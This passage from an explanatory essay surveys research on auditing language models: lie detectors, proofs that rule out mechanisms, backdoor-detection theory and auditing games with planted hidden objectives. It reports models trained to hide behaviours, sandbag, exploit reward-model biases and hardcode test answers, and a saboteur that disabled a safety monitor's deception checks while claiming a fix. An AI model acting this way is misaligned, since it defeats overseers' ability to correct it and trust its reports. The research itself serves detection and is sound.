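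Angelou and Smith propose studying the abilities a model would likely need for strategic deception, such as modelling what users think and understanding its own situation. Language models show these abilities often enough for researchers to experiment on them without waiting for a model to scheme. This also makes it hard for Hubinger's precursor checking to clear a current model, which Angelou and Smith think probably has all of these abilities to some degree.

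### Can anyone label the examples?

Whichever definition auditors choose, they need examples of models that meet it and models that don't. Otherwise they cannot estimate how often a detector would miss a dangerous mechanism. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to detecting it.

Researchers describe two problems besides the difficulty of telling plans from reflexes. One is role play. In MASK, a widely used honesty test, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. The other problem is that the model may recognize that it is being tested. When the researchers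 asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts was likely to have, it very often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

The other problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to this identity so firmly that they think it may have come to believe it. If so, its answers were honest. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

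Both problems arise because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. We usually infer what someone believes from what they do and what they want. We can guess what animals want, such as food and safety, but a language model's beliefs and wants are both uncertain. Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Smith and colleagues describe a man who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. It may be unclear whether he thinks it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but either way he believes he can't use it to get in. The difference between role play and deceit does matter to an auditor, because the two predict different behaviour when the stakes are real.

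The most promising response is to test whether a model says things it believes are untrue, whatever its reason, instead of trying to identify deceptive intent. For many plain facts, researchers can find out what a model believes by asking in several neutral ways and checking that its answers agree. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they point out that role play and changed beliefs can still lead researchers to mislabel statements.

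Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested the reply in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models questions neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 kinds of situation and eight model families. When another language model, GPT-5, reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

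They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie. On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability could recognise another, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. The detectors seem to have learned what particular situations look like rather than a general sign of lying.

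A false statement is not always a lie. In one experiment, researchers showed models examples in which the starred answer was always right, then starred an answer to a new question. The models often chose the starred answer even when it was wrong, then justified it from the content of the question. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the real reason. It would then be producing a plausible reason without concealing anything.

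The results offer the reply some support. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no extra training. However, some transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which makes the lie easy to spot, and the labels relied on another language model's judgement. So it is hard to say how well the method would detect a lie with no visible motive.

A model can also deceive without saying anything false, as the loan summaries may have done through their choice of words. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests following up by asking the model whether it answered as the user would expect if the user knew everything. The auditor supplies the answer "yes" for the model and checks whether a lie detector reacts. That "yes" would be false if the model had concealed something,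 but it is not yet known whether detectors work on answers that a model did not choose itself.

Even with better detectors, auditors would still have to persuade people who can't inspect the evidence themselves. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour. For instance, if a method seems to detect malign reasoning inside a model, that reasoning should also predict what the model does. Auditors therefore have a reason to combine definitions of a dangerous mechanism, using behaviour to check what a probe or causal test appears to have found.

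*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers there voted on which tests would do most to build trust in such methods. Their first choice was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. The first team knows what it trained the model to do, so the label is less open to dispute. But Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning shapes a model's actions directly and its beliefs only indirectly. A team that tries to train a strategic deceiver may instead produce something closer to the opossum.

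## Can a mechanism be ruled out while the algorithm stays unknown?

Suppose an auditor has defined the dangerous mechanism, but several explanations of the model still pass every test. The auditor has not recovered the exact algorithm but may still be able to rule out the mechanism. This conclusion follows from the definitions of the two aims and is not a published result.

### What the surviving explanations have to agree on

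Let S be the set of surviving explanations and t the true one. Exact recovery requires that t is the only member of S. Exclusion requires two things:

- t is in S, and
- no explanation in S contains the dangerous mechanism.

Neither condition limits the size of S. S could contain one explanation or, as with the XOR network, tens of thousands, as long as they all lack the mechanism.

Take two algorithms for XOR:

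(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

Suppose both algorithms remain possible. The auditor can still conclude that the network does not ignore b, because both algorithms depend on both inputs. But the auditor cannot yet rule out that the network computes "a AND b" as a step, because the first algorithm does and the second does not. Settling this requires an experiment that distinguishes the two. The step could matter if a and b were each a sign that nobody is watching, since later training might connect a unit that detects both signs to something harmful.

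The claim about ignoring b concerns only the input-output function. All explanations that match the network on every input agree about such claims, so it doesn't matter if there are many of them. The claim about "a AND b" concerns an intermediate step, on which these explanations can disagree. When several explanations remain, an audit can therefore rule out a property only if they all agree that it is absent.

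Making sure that t is in S is harder. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which candidate algorithms to test. An auditor might never think of the true one, or might reject it because the test assumed the wrong form of storage. If the auditor had thought of only the second XOR algorithm, every survivor would lack "a AND b", whatever the network really does. Adding a candidate can turn a clean result into an open question but never the reverse, so someone who wants a clean result has a reason to stop looking early.

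Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so an auditor who wants to rule out a mechanism needs a way to show that a claim holds under all of them at once.

### Proofs that don't depend on one explanation

A mathematical proof can do this for claims about behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no ReLU units. The researchers then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

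There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is impossible for a model with a realistic range of inputs. A compact proof takes less computation because it uses an explanation of how the network works.

In this case, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. In the list 12, 50, 47, 3, the number 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47, so the network outputs 50, and the order of the list hardly matters.

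Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | about 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate pathways and the small role of order | about 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The rest of the explanation as well | about 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

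The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that combine them. The sub-cubic proof is shorter still because it treats groups of small numbers alike, since the head gives them little weight.

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. A proof accounts for everything the explanation leaves out by assuming that those parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Among proofs of the same type, they found tighter bounds for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of each number. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a tighter bound, and better understanding also allows shorter proofs.

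A wrong explanation cannot make the bound false. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, for any network of this design. The explanation only helps people write an efficient program. If it is wrong, the program returns a low number. If two auditors with rival explanations prove bounds of 60 and 80 per cent for the same network, both bounds are valid, and a reader can rely on the 80 per cent without deciding which auditor understands the network better.

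*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations that researchers have found by any other means, because accurate explanations tend to give tighter bounds and simple ones tend to give shorter proofs.

The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors add up. The attention weights in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that such errors often stay small across layers for no reason that can be stated briefly.

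They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, much as ARC does when it estimates a small network's accuracy without a guarantee. That may be good enough for predicting average performance, but it is riskier for ruling out a mechanism, because it assumes that the unexplained parts behave like noise, and a hidden mechanism among them would not.

### Why a bound on accuracy does not show that a mechanism is absent

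A guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves up to about 790,000 lists on which the network might do anything. One of those lists would be enough for a backdoor, which is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger.

Even a proof of perfect accuracy would cover only the network's answers on these lists. Both XOR algorithms are right on every input, so no bound on accuracy could show whether a network computes "a AND b". An accuracy bound also could not rule out a dormant mechanism that has no effect on these lists but would influence the answer on other inputs.

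An auditor could try to prove directly that a model never produces a harmful output. The method of Gross and colleagues can bound the average of any formally defined score, so the auditor could score harmful outputs 1 and all others 0, then try to prove that the average over every possible input is exactly zero. That would rule out the harmful behaviour whichever explanation of the model is correct. Proving that the average is below one in a million would be much weaker, because an attacker could search for the exceptions and use them repeatedly. The score would also be very hard to define formally for answers in ordinary language, though it is easy to define for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

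### A dispute about group operations

Proofs of this kind have helped clarify a disagreement about what a network computes. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

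Two earlier teams studied such networks and reached different conclusions. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that its units work with families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. Each unit helps determine whether the answer belongs to a certain family, and if it does not, the network assigns higher probability to the answers outside that family.

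Wu and colleagues found that both teams had identified real patterns in the units but that neither had fully explained how the units work together. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices move these vectors onto one another. With five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and rearranging the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. Wu and colleagues proved that a single set of a unit's input weights fits this description if and only if it fits both of the earlier ones. The two earlier accounts therefore didn't contradict each other about these weights.

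The new account also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of arrows. The common type has five arrows, so it needs 25 units, while the rare type has at least ten arrows and needs at least 100 units.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by writing programs that build an idealised network from an explanation and compare it with the real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer always leads by at least 5 points in the idealised network, and that the program can prove the lead is at most 3 points smaller in the real network. The real network must then always be right. Under the new account, the idealised network handles all pairs of rearrangements the same way, so the program can check that network's answers to all 14,400 pairs with a single run.

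Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks. Using the new account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took. The program based on families of rearrangements gave no guarantee for any network, because its limit on the difference between the real and idealised networks was always too loose.

The new account also failed for about half of the networks. The researchers inspected these and found that many worked differently from the rest. In some, units that should all have used the same direction used different ones, while others lacked units for some pairs of arrows. For the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the earlier teams had described, so the researchers could not have detected these differences from those patterns alone.

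A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound is only weak evidence against one, because a cleverer proof based on the same informal idea might succeed. Experiments that alter a network's internal values have the opposite weakness, since their results can seem to support a false explanation. Stander and colleagues ran such experiments and got results consistent with their account, but Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true and got results in the same direction. An auditor would do well to use both methods, since experiments are better at refuting an explanation and proofs are better at confirming one.

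For the networks with a 100 per cent guarantee, an auditor also knows that nothing outside the idealised network changes any of the 14,400 answers. This rules out a whole class of interference without identifying everything in the network. But the guarantee covers only the answers, and brute force would have established the same thing more slowly.

### Bounds that cover every good model

Each of these proofs applies to one trained network. An auditor would like a claim that still holds after retraining, for any network the developer might have produced. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) presents a way to make such claims about how much a model depends on a particular input variable.

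They start with a single model and scramble the variable, giving each case the value from another case chosen at random. The variable then carries no information about the right answer. The model's reliance on it is

model reliance = (expected loss with the variable scrambled) / (expected loss without scrambling).

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

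Next, they consider every model in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They call this the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set:

[min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all models f in the Rashomon set.

For example, if the reference model has a loss of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with a loss of up to 0.21. Suppose scrambling the variable raises the loss of the most reliant of these models from 0.20 to 0.22. The top of the range is then 1.1, and no good model in the class depends on the variable more than that. The auditor knows this without knowing which of the models the developer will choose or how any of them works. If the bottom of the range were 1.8, every good model would depend heavily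 on the variable, and retraining on the same data could remove the dependence only by making the model less accurate.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied a flexible class of models that predict its scores. They assumed that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. On that assumption, they found that race, sex and variables that might stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. COMPAS could still use them to a lesser degree.

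The method is also limited as an audit tool because the auditor has to name the variable in advance, and the variable has to be an input, such as race, not an internal step, such as "a AND b". Reliance is an average, so it can miss a rare trigger. Suppose a model with a 5 per cent error rate has a backdoor triggered by one value of a variable, and that value occurs once in a million cases. Scrambling the variable would raise the error rate to at most 5.0002 per cent. That gives a reliance of 1.00004, which an auditor would read as almost no dependence on the variable.

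Related variables can also widen the range for each variable. If age and wealth carry much of the same information, some good models may rely on one and some on the other. Fisher and colleagues offer a second measure that isolates the information unique to a variable by scrambling it only among cases that match on the other variables. They also give efficient ways to calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but leave neural networks as an open problem.

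### Do two networks share an algorithm that nobody has named?

An auditor can also reuse an audit by showing that a new network works like one already examined. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for this that does not require describing the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

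Nobody can list all those networks, so the test samples them. It alters components of each network that are outside its circuit for the task. These changes should not affect the interpretation, so they produce new variants of the same algorithm. The test then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal states into another's.

In each round, the test checks whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and then does the same with the roles reversed. If s is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant over n rounds, then

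congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant in about half of the comparisons. Over 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons, so s, the number of times a network is closer to its own variant, would be close to 100. If s is 110, the congruity is 0.9. If the interpretations differ, each network should nearly always be closer to its own variant. For example, if s is 198, the congruity is 0.02.

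Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its contents. For each algorithm they built 100 transformers with different designs and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

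They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Earlier researchers had found that the models' circuits are similar within each family but differ between the two. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The smallest and largest Pythia models came out as equivalent, even though the largest has over 15 times as many parameters. If this held more widely, an auditor could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

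They also compared the way GPT-2 predicts the next word with the way it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and symbols, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. A middling score like 0.48 is hard to use in an audit, because the two processes might share harmless steps and differ in the one that matters.

An auditor who had ruled out a mechanism in one sorting network could use the test after retraining to check whether the new network has the same type of solution before reusing the result. But the test starts from a circuit for each network and treats everything outside that circuit as irrelevant. A mechanism that stays inactive on the test sentences would be in the part that the test alters freely. High congruity on name completion therefore doesn't show that a large model lacks a mechanism that the small one lacks. And if both networks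 contained a mechanism that the first audit missed, an auditor who relied on their equivalence would miss it again.

### When can an auditor detect a backdoor?

None of these methods establishes that a network has no backdoor at all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when detection is possible even in principle. They study a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

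1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks one input from this source, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function. A defender who guesses wins half the time, so a good defence has to do much better.

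The order of the steps is crucial because an attacker who saw the trigger x* before choosing f could defeat even a defender with unlimited computing power. The attacker could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and 0 on everything else, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input and 0 on everything else. These functions differ on x*, as the game requires. But in both cases the defender sees a function that returns 1 on a single random input, and so cannot tell whether it is f or f*.

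With the proper order, success depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, then

best chance of winning = max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) is proportional to dε up to constant factors. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender can nearly always win. If it affects one input in a thousand, dε is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

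The defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to judge whether the function's answer to it is normal. To do so, the defender trains a new function on a sample of the given function's answers and compares the two functions' answers to the suspicious input. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because they are less likely to appear in the sample, so the new function will probably give the same answer as the original function, before the backdoor was inserted. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions' answers.

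The general version of this defence takes exponential time, so it is impractical. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever the functions can be learned quickly from examples. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Here a circuit is a network of logic gates, not part of a trained model.

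A defender who has no suspicious input to examine faces a harder task. Christiano and colleagues report a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal. This defender's task is closer to that of an auditor who wants to clear a model before release. The defence in the game works more like a monitor, which checks each input as it arrives and never has to declare the model safe.

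### A defence that doesn't need the algorithm

The defender can do well against decision trees without learning or understanding the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, each question along a path halves the number of inputs that continue down it. A leaf that comes after 20 questions therefore applies to about one input in a million.

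The defender runs the suspicious input through the tree, counts the questions, and raises an alarm if there are too many. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching a leaf that is 20 or more questions deep, so false alarms are rare.

A backdoor, however, requires at least one of the two trees to make many checks on the trigger. Suppose the original tree makes m checks on it and the altered tree makes m*. Every input that gives the same results on these checks reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees disagree on all such inputs, which make up at least a fraction 2<sup>−(m + m*)</sup> of all inputs. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2<sup>40</sup>, then m + m* must be at least 40, so either m or m* must be at least 20. The original tree rarely makes that many checks on a random input, so the altered tree almost certainly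 makes them on the trigger, and the defender will notice.

The defence works without the defender ever finding out what the tree is for. Any rare exception in a decision tree leaves the same kind of trace, however the attacker constructs it, so one simple check covers every implementation of the danger. This is the ideal situation for ruling out a mechanism. Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it uses the way the function reaches its answer.

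Other kinds of function may not leave such an obvious trace. Looking for steps that receive an unusual combination of values won't always catch a backdoor in a logical formula. Thomas Read found a formula with a single exceptional input in which every step receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in another form would expose the exception, so a more sophisticated check might work. Christiano and colleagues say the field lacks examples of mechanistic defences, and they give none for neural networks.

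Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because of an analogy with deceptive models. The original function corresponds to a cooperative model, and the altered one to a model that cooperates except on inputs that were rare in training. The analogy fails in one important way, because the trigger in the game is random and nothing guarantees that a deceptive model's triggers are. Defences that train a new function are also less convincing against deception, because similar training may have produced it. They have more hope for mechanistic defences. If a model uses certain cues to infer that it is in training, a defence that recognises this step might carry over from artificial backdoors to real deception.

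### Would full understanding escape these limits?

Fully understanding the model would remove some of these difficulties. An auditor who knew the true algorithm would not have to worry about whether it was among the surviving explanations, and could settle questions about intermediate steps such as "a AND b". If the algorithm were readable, the auditor would also see any exceptional input that it listed explicitly.

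Full understanding of a model would not remove the computational limit on detecting backdoors. In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the defender already has a complete description of the function, just as an auditor with full access has all the weights. A fast method that turned any circuit into an algorithm so clear that the auditor could always recognise a backdoor would itself be a fast defence, and they have shown that none exists for circuits in general, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. A method for full understanding would therefore have to be slow, fail on some circuits or leave some backdoors unrecognised.

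As with the search for circuits, the worst case may not be typical. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of circuit in their proof, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to read in a looser sense. Any structure that makes trained networks easier to read would help auditors both recover the exact algorithm and rule out dangerous mechanisms. The theorem is no reason to expect exact recovery to succeed when exclusion fails.

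Some questions would remain even if networks were easy to read. In the example where the attacker sees the trigger first, the altered function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An auditor can understand that function fully and quickly, but nothing in it reveals the trigger, because the attack removed an exception from the original function. To know that something is wrong, the auditor needs to know what the function was supposed to do.

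Knowing how a model was trained could help in such cases. Developers have the training data and can record the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be enough to find a trigger even when the finished model is hard to interpret. They call for new versions of the game in which the defender learns how the attacker constructed the function.

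## How often do auditors find hidden objectives planted on purpose?

Olah's team used the auditing game to measure its progress, and researchers also play it with language models. One team plants a hidden objective or another concealed behaviour, and the auditors investigate the model with an agreed set of tools. The first team then scores the auditors' answer. Unlike the defender in the backdoor game, these auditors start without a suspicious input and have to work out what kind of problem the model has.

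### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic and published in 2025. The objective they planted involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models can have systematic biases that give high scores to answers people would not prefer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

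Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). With only four teams, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four also looked for the same objective in one model, so their results are weak evidence of how they would do with a different objective or model.

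One technique in the game was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into features, each of which ideally has a single meaning. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a behavioural test in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that this may reveal a model's secret because the model learns to keep it mainly when it writes as the assistant.

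People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced human auditors with an AI agent, a language model that chooses and uses tools over many steps. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it in 42 per cent.

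Interpretability tools and a tool that searches the training data by meaning were the most useful. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. Anthropic warns that the rates may not be representative because it developed and tested the agent on the same game. Outside auditors would also struggle to repeat this approach because, as Cywiński and colleagues point out, developers generally let them see only a model's inputs and outputs before release.

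### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models.

To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. These models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that drew out admissions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models on the new answers. In half of the models, they also penalised the original admissions, which made those models better at hiding the behaviour.

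The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten predictions about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
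| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Neither requires access to the model's internals. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

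The tools that use the model's internals were less effective. They included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a direction to the model's internal state) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training.

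The agent's tools made a large difference in some cases. In one version of a model with planted scepticism towards laws that regulate AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. With prefilling and a helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. No internal tool helped to reveal another planted behaviour, favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. However, when the target model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which helped the agent find the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

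How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On this hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

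### When good evidence doesn't help the auditor

A tool can produce accurate evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent from methods that were working. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim to have faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found another, concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that had read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions to the model themselves.

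The agent also failed to interpret nearly complete evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent could easily check a hypothesis once it had one, but it didn't come up with the right one from the features alone.

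A stronger agent might close some of this gap. The audit's sensitivity still depends on the auditor as well as the tool, so a developer can't treat the tool's accuracy as the audit's sensitivity.

### Secret words and encoded instructions

Cywiński and colleagues studied a narrower task, in which a model uses knowledge that it denies having. They trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The third answers as though it knows whether the user is male or female. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

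When the auditor demanded the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's messages each revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, though guessing the gender would be right half the time. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word, but prefilling did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

Tools that read a model's internals also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. On ordinary prompts, where a model has to use its secret to answer, these tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the models before the secret training. Those readings helped only with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from what the models learned in that training.

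The internal tools did worse on direct demands because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its internal state. An auditor who reads a model's internals only while it refuses could find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model has no secret.

### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is instructed to identify it. The agent must make ten guesses even if it has found nothing, so the benchmark measures sensitivity but not the false-alarm rate. An auditing game has to include harmless models to measure both.

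Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the functions that detect deception return empty results and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts in all, and a researcher who normally works on such audits then had two hours to classify the models.

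He classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent and each of the two benign models one below 50 per cent. But the sample is small. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty, and a method that wrongly flags 78 per cent of benign models would clear both about as often.

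The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but the averages hid this evidence because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved as well as the version of Claude on sale at the time.

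None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the game was a basic test. Concealment can make the task much harder. Taylor and colleagues ran a game about sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the sandbagging models. According to the post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, some of the planted sandbaggers were probably too similar to harmless models that hadn't been prompted well enough to show what they could do.

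Automated auditors are still changing quickly. Anthropic's agent for broad testing found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in 2025, but people had to review the many transcripts it produced. In January 2026, Anthropic released a version of Petri with better measures for dealing with models that recognise they are being tested. In April, it introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

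### What the successful auditors found

The successful auditors found out what a model was doing or what it knew, and none of these games required them to recover an exact algorithm. In AuditBench, a correct description of the behaviour was enough. With the secret-keeping models, a single word or a guess at the user's gender could be enough. The agents used the helpful features to decide what to ask, then confirmed their suspicions through the model's behaviour.

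Auditors can detect a planted objective even if several explanations of how the model works remain possible. The four versions of a flattering model in AuditBench might flatter users through different internal mechanisms, but the correct audit finding is the same for all four. This is an advantage over exact recovery, which would require a separate account of each version.

Ruling out an objective is different. Each success rate estimates

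P(auditor finds it | this kind of behaviour, planted in this way, with these tools).

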